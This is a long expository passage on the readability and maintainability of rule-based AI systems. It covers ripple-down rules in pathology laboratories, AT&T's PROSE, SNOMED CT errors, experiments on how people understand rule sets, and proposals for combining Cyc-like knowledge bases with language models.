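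Gaines and Compton illustrate this with real thyroid cases. Their example uses three measurements: T3, a thyroid hormone; FTI, an index of a second thyroid hormone; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Each diagnosis has a number, and each rule below has the number of the case that prompted it.

- Default rule: the diagnosis is 0, no thyroid disorder.
- Rule 2: IF T3 is low AND FTI is low, THEN the diagnosis is 32.
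- Rule 25, an exception to rule 2: IF TSH is high, THEN the diagnosis is 11.

Case 41 has low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert says it should be 15. The program then retrieves case 25, which it stored when the expert added rule 25, and shows how the two patients differ. Patient 41 was sick and patient 25 was not, patient 25 was ovulating and patient 41 was not, and only patient 41's record had an entry for borderline TSH. The expert chooses the sickness, and the program attaches a new rule:

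- Rule 41, an exception to rule 25: IF the patient is sick, THEN the diagnosis is 15.

Case 25 still gets diagnosis 11, because that patient was not sick. The new rule also has no effect on a sick patient with normal T3, because the program never reaches it for that patient.

Case 79 shows how much freedom the expert has in choosing a rule's conditions. It also has low T3 and low FTI, but no TSH result, so rule 25 fails and the program gives diagnosis 32 instead of the correct diagnosis, 14. To write a new rule, the expert compares the case with case 2 and uses two of the differences, the missing TSH result and an entry marking the patient as hypothyroid. The expert also adds sickness as a condition, presumably for a medical reason, although both patients were sick. The program will try the new rule only when rule 2 holds and rule 25 does not.

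A new rule can therefore change the conclusion only for cases that would otherwise have received the conclusion it corrects. This is a much stronger guarantee than XCON's maintainers had, but the new rule can still be wrong. Suppose that before case 41 the laboratory had correctly given 50 patients diagnosis 11, and three of them were sick. Patients like those three would now get diagnosis 15, and the comparison with case 25 would not reveal the mistake. Someone would have to notice it in a later report and add another exception.

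### Exceptions and extra conclusions

The basic version gives one conclusion per case, but a blood test may call for several comments. A later version tries all the top-level rules, then the exceptions to each rule that held, and gives the conclusion at the end of every path. When the output is wrong, the expert states which conclusions are incorrect and which are missing. The program then determines where the new rules belong, according to Kang, Preston and Compton in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*.

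This would have prevented the mail-order firm's mistake with the unpadded vase. The employee would have marked the padding as correct and the declaration as missing, and the program would have added a separate rule for declarations.

Checking is harder in this version, because many stored cases may reach a new top-level rule. The expert picks conditions for the rule, and the program looks for a stored case that meets them but should not get the new conclusion. If it finds one, the expert adds a condition to exclude that case, which usually excludes others too, and the program searches again. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues report in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that the expert had to look at only two or three stored cases, even when up to 600 could reach a rule.

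Kang and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets, one of them from GARVAN-ES1. A program that had learned from the whole data set took the expert's place and chose the conditions for each new rule. They repeated every test with the cases in nine random orders and measured errors on a held-back last quarter of the cases. The knowledge bases were about as accurate as those a machine-learning program built from the same cases, except when the simulated expert picked conditions at random. This suggests that the method can cope with imperfect choices and an unlucky order of cases. The tests involved no people, so they couldn't measure whether anyone understood the knowledge bases.

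### What pathology laboratories reported

Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, and other knowledge bases later used the same method. One was PEIRS, which generated comments on a wide range of chemical tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Pacific Knowledge Systems later sold the method to laboratories. Most of the figures below come from *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book by Compton and Byeong Ho Kang.

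| Knowledge base | Rules | Time spent adding rules |
|---|---|---|
| GARVAN-ES1, original | About 650 | About two rules a day |
| GARVAN-ES1, rebuilt | About 550, and simpler | About ten rules an hour |
| PEIRS, early 1990s | 2,000 to 2,400 | About 3 minutes per rule |
| One laboratory's knowledge base over eight years | 3,000 | About 28 hours in the first year, then about 10 hours or less a year |
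| The largest one in use at a laboratory | About 16,000 | Not stated |

The eight-year record is the most informative because it covers the period in which other systems became harder to change. It shows about 100 hours of work in total, or two minutes per rule, and the work did not increase as the knowledge base grew. In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues found from several years of the company's logs that experts could likewise add rules very quickly, whatever the size or age of the knowledge base.

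PEIRS began routine work with about 200 rules. A doctor training in chemical pathology added the rest while the system was in use, without help from a knowledge engineer. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, which a pathologist checked. The rules were still manageable when PEIRS stopped running after about four years. It stopped because the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

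These times leave out much of the work. Before adding a rule, a pathologist has already read the report and noticed what is unusual about it, so the two minutes cover only selecting those features on a screen. Somebody also has to define the data and connect the program to the laboratory's other software, which is a major issue in every installation, according to the appendix. The comparison between two rules a day and ten an hour probably overstates the new method's advantage too, since the people who rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 already had years of cases and knew what the conclusions should be.

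Most of the evidence comes from the method's developers, and Compton owns a small share of the company, according to the appendix. But the method's spread is hard to explain if it did not work. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports about 100 of the company's knowledge bases in 14 laboratories. The later appendix lists more than 800 at over 90 sites, producing more than 28 million patient reports a year. Laboratories also kept adding rules after the company began charging by use.

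### Could anyone read the whole thing?

Rule 41 is quick to read but badly misleading alone. It appears to mean that every sick patient has diagnosis 15. To find out what it means, a reader has to collect the conditions on the path above it (low T3, low FTI, high TSH and sickness) and account for the rules that failed on the way. Compton and colleagues describe the basic structure as extremely unbalanced, much like one long list with exceptions attached. The two-hundredth rule on that list applies only when the conditions of the previous 199 have all failed.

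Mistaken rules also stay in the knowledge base. Richards describes an expert who enters the rule that an animal with black spots is a leopard, then meets a spotted toad. The expert can cancel the rule by attaching an exception that always applies and gives no conclusion. The leopard rule is still there, as clear as before, but it no longer has an effect.

Repetition makes the knowledge base even harder to read. The program can't use a rule from one branch in another, so an expert may have to enter the same knowledge several times. In practice this took experts less time than the developers had feared. Richards reports that an expert usually reached a precise enough rule after two or three cases, and commercial versions can apply one correction in several places automatically. The copies still take up space, and a reader who finds one has no reason to suspect that there are others.

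Software for browsing the tree helps a person find a rule and see which cases it has handled, but reading all 16,000 rules at one minute each would still take about 270 hours. That is nearly three times as long as one laboratory spent adding rules to its knowledge base over eight years. The pathologists don't need to read them all, because to correct a comment they read one report, the conclusion they disagree with and a few stored cases.

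Ripple-down rules thus make a knowledge base easier to maintain without making it readable as a whole or much more predictable. Richards describes an experimental version that asked users for missing facts. It did poorly in simulations, and the suspected reason was that even a small change to a case could send it down a different path, which users would find very hard to anticipate.

Another response was to have the program warn its users whenever a case differed from those it had already processed. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes this simple strategy, which spares experts from writing rules for situations that hardly ever occur. In PEIRS's field, such a program needed extra knowledge to avoid silly warnings, for example about whether a male patient was ovulating.

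Researchers also tried to make ripple-down rules more compact by letting rules share intermediate concepts. A definition of "mammal", for example, could appear in the conditions of many other rules. Changing it could change conclusions elsewhere, and the developers reported trouble keeping the knowledge base consistent. Another version, for a call centre, let people edit old rules and share them between branches. Richards thought it might become harder to maintain as it grew. The basic method works because each piece of knowledge has only one use. Sharing concepts would make the whole easier to read, but it also spreads the effects of a change.

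### PROSE and a logic with fewer words

AT&T's PROSE did share knowledge, and its field, configuring telephone equipment, was much closer to XCON's. It started in 1990 with a machine for routing digital signals. A full installation had nine tall frames with up to four shelves each, and there were probably more than 100,000 valid arrangements. Salespeople, engineers and customers had been using different guides, spreadsheets and small programs, many out of date. AT&T wanted a single description of each product that everyone could use.

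Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues studied XCON's history. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, they considered its most serious drawback to be the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, so the team could not avoid frequent updates and looked for a better way to write the knowledge down.

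They chose C-Classic, a description logic, in which an author defines kinds of things by their properties and relations and a program works out what follows. C-Classic allowed only a few types of statement. An author could not write "not A" and could write "either A or B" only in limited cases. These restrictions let the program compute the consequences of a description in a reasonable time, whereas Cyc's builders had chosen expressiveness.

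One type of shelf shows how this worked. It had seven slots, which signal cards and monitoring cards had to share, so PROSE contained the rule

signal cards ≤ 7 − monitoring cards.

Another rule calculated how many signal cards a customer needed by dividing the number of lines by 28 and subtracting the number of "common" cards, of which a shelf could have at most one. For example, a shelf with 224 lines and one common card needs 224 / 28 − 1 = 7 signal cards. If the customer also wants two monitoring cards, there is room for only five signal cards. PROSE reports the contradiction, and the customer decides whether to give up some lines or the monitoring.

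Neither rule specifies what the program should do next, so neither depends on the order in which the customer states the requirements. Digital's RIME kept instructions about what to do next in the rule language but made it clearer where they belonged. PROSE's developers described the product in C-Classic and used ordinary software to search for a configuration.

C-Classic also checked the descriptions themselves. Whenever someone loaded a new version of the knowledge base, it worked out where each definition belonged among the others and reported contradictions. Wright and colleagues compared this to a programming language that rejects a program for using a number where text is required. The check could not find a mistake that contradicted nothing else in the knowledge base. If someone had wrongly entered eight slots for the shelf, PROSE would have accepted orders that the factory could not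 build.

Product experts could catch some of these mistakes. Wright and colleagues report that people with engineering or business backgrounds could understand the C-Classic descriptions with a little help, and that an expert usually took part in the team's reviews of them. Rule writers could also attach a note to each rule. The note for the shelf rule explained that both types of card use the same seven slots. R1's rules about backplanes lacked this kind of explanation. Other restrictions came from marketing or manufacturing, so nobody could have worked them out from the hardware.

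The developers reported good results. A team of seven delivered the first version of PROSE eight months after the initial contact with its users. When AT&T made sweeping changes to the routing machine soon afterwards, the team changed only the knowledge base, and all three user interfaces immediately reflected the new design. Preparing a specification by hand had generally taken one to two weeks. With PROSE, processing an order took 5% to 20% of the previous time.

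This account dates from 1993, when PROSE was three years old. XCON's builder had also called his system easy to extend when it was young. PROSE had a separate knowledge base for each product, and its developers described the system as moderate in size. For the routing machine, the knowledge base made up 15% of the code, and someone who read all of it would still not know how PROSE searched for the cheapest arrangement. The developers still hoped to build tools that would let product experts update the knowledge themselves. PROSE is good evidence that a configurer can stay manageable when products change often, but weaker evidence about what happens after ten years.

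### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a much larger test of description logic. Hospitals and clinics in many countries use its vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of medical concepts to record diagnoses, procedures and other clinical information. It combined an American terminology with a British one when it first appeared in 2002, and an international organisation maintains it.

An author might define appendicitis as a disorder whose form is inflammation and whose site is the appendix. A program called a classifier then lists appendicitis under both inflammatory disorders and disorders of the appendix. If another definition places the appendix in the intestine, the classifier also lists appendicitis under intestinal disorders. A hospital that searches its records for intestinal disorders will then find patients with appendicitis, although nobody entered that link by hand. With hundreds of thousands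 of concepts, authors would overlook many such links if they had to enter each one.

The classifier spreads mistakes just as efficiently. If an author mistakenly places the leg within the pelvis, the classifier will infer that a broken toe is a disorder of the pelvis, because the toe is part of the foot and the foot is part of the leg. Nobody would find the mistake by studying the definition of a broken toe, which is readable and correct.

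Rector, Brandt and Schneider reported errors of this kind in their 2011 paper *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*. They checked how SNOMED CT classified a set of common clinical problems that they needed for two practical projects, and found major faults affecting heart attacks, diabetes and high blood pressure. Most of the faults were systematic, and some came from the general scheme for representing anatomy. They concluded that they could not rely on the classification as it stood for their projects.

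Rector and colleagues could still trace the faults to their sources. They changed a suspect definition, ran the classifier again, and checked that the change had only the intended effects. In many cases they could not have found the cause without the classifier. This comes close to what maintainability requires, because a person can see what else a change will affect before releasing it. Someone who knows enough medicine to recognise a wrong effect still has to read the list of effects. Rector and colleagues called their study preliminary and did not try to estimate an overall error rate. The study is also from 2011, so it does not show how many of these faults remain.

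### How the three compare

| | Ripple-down rules in laboratories | PROSE | SNOMED CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Short rules that mislead without their path | Good for product experts with a little help | Single definitions are fairly clear |
| Traceability | The path and the stored cases | The program records what each conclusion depends on | The classifier can identify the definitions behind a link |
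| Justification | The features an expert chose, without the medical theory | Short notes on some rules | Mostly absent, since definitions state what a disorder is |
| Predictability | Poor for unfamiliar cases | Good for checking an order, less so for the search | Poor by reading, but a program can compute the result |
| Maintainability | Very good, because changes stay local | Good in its first three years | Workable, with repeated checks |
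| Breadth of task | Comments or labels in one field | One product at a time | Most of medicine, but only naming and classifying |
| Rate of change | Whenever an expert rejects a result | Up to about half the knowledge a year for some products | Regular releases |
| Main cost | A few minutes of an expert's time per rule, plus installation | A small team of developers | A permanent organisation |

All three had narrower jobs than Cyc. A pathology program attaches comments to a report, and SNOMED CT places a concept among other concepts. Neither has to plan a treatment or predict what a patient will do next. The laboratories also had a pathologist who read the output as part of the job and so noticed errors. Cyc's staff had no comparable stream of cases for checking its common-sense knowledge.

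Ripple-down rules have spread less widely than might be expected given how little work they take. In almost every industrial application that the appendix lists, someone who had already worked with the method introduced it. Compton and Kang wrote *Ripple-Down Rules* partly to give other people that experience. They call the method counter-intuitive, perhaps because the builder must leave a wrong rule in place and add another beneath it. A programmer who wants a tidy knowledge base will be tempted to correct the old rule directly, but would then have to check the cases its exceptions handle, because the correction would affect those too.

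## Do people understand large sets of rules when they are tested?

A pathologist who corrects a ripple-down rule looks at one report and a few stored cases, and never has to understand the whole knowledge base. Experiments can show how well people do when they have to understand more than a single report and a few cases. Researchers give volunteers a small set of rules and a question, then record their answers, how long they took and how hard they found the task.

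People usually understand a single condition correctly. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw models for judging loans and online fraud, written in four forms. For every form, at least 92% of answers about how a stated condition affected the prediction were correct. Preferences varied more. People who worked in finance or risk chose a plain directional rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers chose forms that add up points in 72% of theirs.

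### What slows people down

The layout of a set of rules affects how well people understand it. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested business students who had never used decision tables, trees or lists of rules. The students used each one to decide a credit case, checked whether a statement agreed with it, and judged whether two of them were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules.

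In the successful tables, every case fit exactly one entry, so readers never had to decide which of two matching rules took priority. ONCOCIN's specialists had also found tables easier to read than lists. But each extra yes-or-no condition can double the size of a table, so tables suit one small decision better than a whole knowledge base.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people use a set of rules as it becomes more complicated. The rules described the food or medicine preferences of invented aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might state that when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy or vegetables. Participants either predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was right, or worked out whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien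 changed.

The researchers ran six experiments, each with 150 people recruited online. They dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 52 to 70 people per experiment. Many of those dropped were probably rushing to get paid, but the results still cover only people who had already shown they could use such rules. The table gives the average change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

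| Change | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the rule set | 1.0 seconds longer | 1.2 seconds longer |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 seconds longer | 2.4 seconds longer |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds longer | 1.9 seconds longer |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds longer | 6.0 seconds longer |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | 7.9 seconds shorter | 13.0 seconds shorter |

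Only the two results about concepts were statistically reliable in both settings. Repeated conditions had no reliable effect in either. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed.

The participants were slower when rules used a defined name for a combination of conditions, possibly because they had to look in two places instead of one. For example, if several rules depend on the weather being rainy and the alien being grumpy, someone writing the rules can define that combination once as "gloomy" and use the name everywhere, which makes the rules shorter. The result is awkward for builders of large knowledge bases. Cyc and SNOMED CT depend on thousands of shared concepts, and a reader who doesn't know one has to look it up.

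Intermediate concepts should be less of a burden for people who use the same ones every day. Lage's participants used each invented concept for only one question, while a physician already knows what "Gram-negative" means. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work by Schmid and others, in which people sometimes followed a program more quickly when it used intermediate concepts they could recognise.

Size also matters less when a reader needs only part of the rules. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people 98 questions about decision trees, in which each answer leads down a branch to the next question. The trees had between 3 and 11 end points. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to read to answer, and less on the tree's total size. By this measure, a laboratory's 16,000 ripple-down rules may be easier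 to understand than their number suggests, if most reports involve a short path. R1, which applied about 1,000 rules to an average order, would still be very hard to follow.

### Short logical explanations

Even an explanation of three or four lines can defeat a trained reader. Take these invented statements:

- Anything that drinks is a plant.
- Anything that drinks only rainwater is fussy.
- Anything fussy is a plant.

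Together they imply that everything is a plant, including the watering can. The can drinks nothing, so in formal logic it drinks only rainwater and therefore counts as fussy. A person can know this meaning of "only" and still fail to notice that it applies here.

Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied such difficulties in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011). OWL is a standard language for ontologies, based on description logic. In OWL, a "justification" is a minimal set of statements that yields a conclusion. It works like a trace, because it shows where the conclusion came from but not why the statements are true. The group devised a score to predict how hard each justification would be to understand, then asked students who had been taught OWL whether the conclusions followed from the statements. The students generally did worse on the justifications rated as hard.

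This limits how much a perfect trace can help. A program can reduce thousands of statements to the few that matter, and SNOMED CT's classifier helped Rector's group do this. But a person still has to understand how those few fit together.

### Accepting advice and understanding it

Some experiments on explanation measured whether people believed an expert system's advice. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered a trace of its reasoning, a justification for its rules, or an account of its strategy. Clancey had distinguished much the same kinds of knowledge in MYCIN. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

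This result is consistent with Teach and Shortliffe's finding that physicians said they wanted explanations, and it suggests that MYCIN left out the kind that professionals find most convincing. But an auditor who becomes more confident in a conclusion hasn't necessarily become better at telling whether it is right. Ye and Johnson expected their results to carry over to other fields in which decisions have serious consequences and nobody can readily check them. Misplaced confidence would also be hardest to discover in those fields.

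A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), tested acceptance and understanding separately. Healthy people were asked to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose insulin doses with a computer's advice. Some received rules as explanations, for example that the program advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others saw similar past situations or received no explanation.

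The rules slightly improved people's understanding of how the program would behave. But both kinds of explanation also seemed to persuade people to follow its advice when it was wrong, and neither led to better doses than giving no explanation. The researchers had expected bare rules not to be very persuasive. They suggest that the explanations failed to help because they covered only one decision at a time and left out the reasons behind it. These participants had little besides the explanations to judge the advice by, unlike the chemistry professors who marked Project Halo, who could reject a poor explanation because they already knew the subject.

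A longer rule can be easier to believe but harder to use. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about how plausible they found various rules. They found no general preference for short rules, and in two of the four subject areas people leaned towards longer ones. An extra condition can make a rule sound better informed, though it also gives the reader one more thing to check. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days would be easy to apply, but nobody would believe it.

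Traces can still be useful. *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) reviews studies in which experts tended to consult traces when they disagreed with a system or wanted to verify its answer. People with less expertise more often used explanations to learn, and wanted justifications and definitions. MYCIN's builders used traces much as these experts did, to find faults. Ye and Johnson's auditors were also experts, but they were evaluating the advice rather than repairing the program.

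### Predicting what the system will do

In two recent experiments, people tried to predict an AI system's decisions, and the results for rules were mixed. For *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous. They explained each network with a decision tree, a list of weights showing how much each property counted, or both. In the main study, 340 people predicted the network's answers and tried to change an answer by altering one property of a wine or mushroom.

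The better format depended on the task. Weights helped most with the wines, whose properties had roughly additive effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose properties did not. People who had to remember the rules did worse than people who could read them on screen. Having to remember the weights hurt performance less. As in Lage's experiments, people found "what if" questions harder than ordinary predictions.

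People can also predict a system well without knowing its rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave participants explanations of an AI's decisions about an unfamiliar type of data, then asked them to predict further decisions and describe the rule behind them. With fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly. Nine gave a wrong rule and two saw no pattern. When the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Testing one ability therefore doesn't reliably show whether someone has the other, though some of the gap may arise because abstract rules are hard to put into words.

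In the largest of the recent experiments, participants never saw any rules. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed ordered by one of 25 algorithms. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. They were most accurate when the algorithm followed a familiar concept, the concept formed a single idea, and the algorithm applied it as they would. If any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance.

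Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, whose workings no participant could have followed, while some of the unpredictable ones only counted certain words. A person can therefore predict a very complicated system better than a simple one when only the complicated one approaches the task as they would. In the same way, the gardener can guess the plant program's advice without having seen its rules. XCON's staff could not rely on this kind of familiarity, because a valid configuration depended on many separate constraints.

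In the recent experiments, as in the older ones, people found it easier to read a rule than to use it to answer a "what if" question. The recent experiments give less support to the idea that one format is best for everyone. The students' success with tables may have depended on their inexperience or on the credit problem, just as the choice between weights and rules depended on the data.

### From ten rules to thousands

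Lage's largest rule sets had ten lines, apart from definitions, while XCON had 6,200 rules in 1987. One second per extra line is not a plausible estimate for XCON. At that rate, all its rules together would have added less than two hours to the time needed to answer a question, but new maintainers took about a year to learn the program. Lage's participants could scan a short list for the line that applied. In XCON, one rule changed the facts that another used, and the order of events mattered.

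The experiments therefore give more reason for concern about large rule sets than for reassurance. People who struggle with three logical statements have more chances to struggle with a larger collection. Even though nearly everyone can interpret one condition about a loan, they may not be able to predict the combined effect of a thousand. Training helps, and a maintainer who knows the subject has advantages over an online recruit. But even with training, XCON was too hard to change for Digital to keep its rule language.

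The laboratory tasks also didn't require any participant to do a maintainer's job, which is to change a rule and consider every case it might affect. In a typical "what if" question, a participant changes a fact about one case and predicts the new answer. The evidence on maintainability therefore still comes mainly from the histories of real systems.

### Are rules inherently easier to understand?

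Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". By his strict test, a model is transparent if a person could take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. People disagree about what is reasonable, but human capacity is limited, so any kind of model will fail the test once it is large enough. An unwieldy list of rules may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network.

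A small example supports him. A network with six inputs, three units in its middle layer and one output has 25 adjustable numbers. Someone could work out its answer with a calculator in a few minutes, far less time than it would take to follow R1 through a thousand rules. Popowski's results also show that people can sometimes predict a system whose calculations they could never carry out.

But the person with the calculator may not know what any of the 25 numbers means. Lipton covers this with a separate test, decomposability, which a model passes if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation. The houseplant rules pass, but the network probably doesn't. If the plant program recommends food for a waterlogged plant, a gardener can point to the feeding rule and dispute it. If the network made the same mistake, there might be no single wrong number to point to.

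Lipton warns against relying too much on this test as well. A part with a clear description can still have an effect that the description doesn't reveal. In a model that predicts flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes age and weakened immunity. The number attached to vaccination looks meaningful by itself but depends on the rest of the model, just as MYCIN's certainty factors depended on the other rules.

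### What do the names contribute?

The names inside a program can make it seem to understand more than it does. Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) made this point in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). If a researcher calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", readers may assume that it understands something, and the researcher may be misled most of all. McDermott proposed calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. The note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later used that phrase for this mistake.

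Replacing the words in a rule with arbitrary symbols helps show how much of its apparent meaning comes from the reader. In the houseplant system, the waterlogging rule becomes "IF G1 AND G2, THEN G3", and the repotting rule becomes "IF G3, THEN G4". The engine works exactly as before, but the rules no longer give the impression that it understands what a root is. Lenat's group used the same method to expose the knowledge missing from a rule about doctors and patients.

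Some of the meaning survives when terms are replaced with codes, because a concept's connections to other concepts also limit what the program will accept. Cyc would still reject a prime number as a biological mother, because the restriction to female animals would remain. The more such connections a knowledge base has, the less it depends on suggestive English names, though a reader then has more to look up.

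The codes would also make the knowledge base almost impossible to correct. SNOMED CT's classifier could infer that a disorder of C1 is a disorder of C2 without any English names, but Rector's group could recognise the mistake only because they knew that C1 was a foot and C2 was a pelvis. A maintainer can therefore hide the names to see what the program can infer, then restore them to check whether those inferences are true.

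## Would a symbolic successor to deep learning be easier to understand?

Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models could not be trusted where mistakes are costly. They described a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in a real journal, by people who had published there. It also told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Language models have become much better since 2023. But Lenat and Marcus also objected that a model could not soundly explain how it had reached an answer, and better accuracy does not remove that objection.

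"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" lists 16 capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, beginning with explanation. A user who keeps asking why should get more and more basic knowledge, ending in first principles or given facts, and should be able to learn the source of each piece. The explanation should also be as short as suits the listener. Among other things, the AI should also withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it, know the limits of its knowledge, and follow ethical principles that anyone affected can inspect.

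Explicit knowledge makes the first of these much easier to provide. If a program reaches its answers by applying written assertions one at a time, a record of the steps shows how it got there, and someone who disagrees with a step knows which assertion to dispute. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it. This is the best argument for a symbolic successor, and Cyc's traces largely support it, although the chemistry professors in Project Halo found that they were not brief.

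### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus did not expect Cyc to replace language models, which knew about more subjects, wrote better English and answered faster. They suggested five ways to combine the two:

- Cyc could challenge a model's false statements.
- Cyc could generate millions of truths that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and developers could train models on them.
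- A model could translate English into rough CycL for Cyc to correct and add to its knowledge base.
- Cyc could draw further conclusions from a conversation, for the model to put into English.
- Cyc could supply the reasons and sources for a conclusion.

Not all of these would make AI easier to understand. A model trained on Cyc's truths might make fewer mistakes, but it would still be a neural network, with no list of assertions to inspect.

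Cycorp had tried something like the last idea with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes had produced very noisy correlations between mutations and diseases, and Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. In one example, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein could speed up a reaction. About ten steps later, that reaction interfered with the normal breakdown of bone, so the patient developed osteoporosis early. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

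Cyc explained the disease here rather than the statistical program, which was the right choice for medical research. This kind of explanation is less satisfactory when people want to understand the AI. Suppose a neural network is given a photograph of a yellow plant and advises the owner to repot it. A rule system then supports the advice with its rules about waterlogging and repotting. That argument may be sound even if the network was responding to a crack in the pot. If so, the network will give the same advice for a healthy plant in a cracked pot, and the earlier explanation gave the owner no reason to expect this. A system that withheld any advice its rules couldn't support would catch this mistake, but it would also withhold good advice whenever a rule was missing.

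### A simpler reasoner

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, accept the 16 requirements and add two of their own, but they consider Cyc too complicated because it has so many reasoning modules. They propose s(CASP), an open-source program that uses a small number of mechanisms. Like MYCIN, it works backwards from a question. Its rules can also depend on the absence of evidence, as in this pair:

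`flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).`

`ab(X) :- penguin(X).`

The first rule means that a bird flies unless something shows it to be abnormal, and the second means that penguins are abnormal. When the answer to a question is no, s(CASP) can prove the negative and print that proof as the explanation. MYCIN's builders had to write special routines to explain why the program had not reached a conclusion.

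A learning program called FOLD can produce these two rules from data about one bird that flies and one penguin that doesn't. The rules are easy to read, but "ab" is only a label for whatever exceptions FOLD has found. A large set of learned rules may need hundreds of these labels, and someone would have to study each one to find out what the cases it covers have in common.

Tudor and colleagues also describe a chatbot that recommends restaurants. A language model turns the customer's remarks into facts, and s(CASP) applies its rules to them, so the trace begins after the translation. If a customer asks for somewhere without stairs because their mother is coming, the model might record only that they want a family restaurant. Even if every rule were right and the trace complete, the chatbot could then recommend a restaurant with stairs. Unlike someone using a language model alone, though,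 the customer can find the mistaken fact because it is written down.

The proposal ends with a table in which s(CASP) fully meets 17 of the 18 requirements, Cyc 7 and deep learning 4. s(CASP)'s own advocates assigned these ratings by judgment rather than from a common test. They fail Cyc on quantifiers, although its builders designed CycL to distinguish sentences like the two about Swedes, kings and mothers. They also credit s(CASP) with abilities shown in separate applications, such as conversation in a chatbot and speed in a simulated household. A single knowledge base that had to do all of this might be much harder to follow. XCON also had a simple engine, but its maintainers still had difficulty with its rules.

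### A public knowledge base

In 2025 more than 50 researchers met to discuss what a modern successor to Cyc should look like. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) propose an open collection of knowledge that people can examine and verify. Engineers could install its modules as easily as software, and each item would come with its source and the context in which it holds. The knowledge could be written as rules, logic or even unambiguous English. Chaudhri and colleagues expect the collection to be most useful where rules already exist and accuracy matters, as in calculating income tax.

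An open collection would remove one of the main obstacles to judging Cyc, because anyone could examine the collection as Clancey examined MYCIN. But contributors would choose their own notation, and Chaudhri and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no easy way to translate between notations. Even within one DARPA team, two groups had to meet to agree on how to represent "supporting" an attack.

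They call human oversight "indispensable" and want people to review whatever machines add. But they also expect large collections to become difficult for casual users to understand, and suggest that a language model could act as a go-between. A user who relies on the model's summary is trusting the model again. The user could check the summary against the assertions it cites, but could not easily notice a relevant assertion it left out. Expert reviewers may also be scarce, because universities are hiring fewer people in the field and attracting fewer students to it.

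### Cyc as a dictionary for neural networks

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI systems to learn enormous models of the world without human-readable labels. *A better open-source human-legible world-model* proposes building a large, clearly labelled knowledge base and matching its entries to variables inside a network. The matches might be fuzzy, with several entries for one variable or several variables for one entry. Byrnes thought Cyc could suit this better than ordinary English because it has a separate term for each meaning of a word. Researchers would test the matches by checking whether the network was consistent with Cyc's content about the matched terms.

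Such a test could expose many wrong labels but would miss some. If someone swapped the labels for left and right, for example, nearly everything would still fit, because left shoes would still go on left feet. To detect the swap, researchers would need facts that distinguish the two sides, such as the usual position of the heart.

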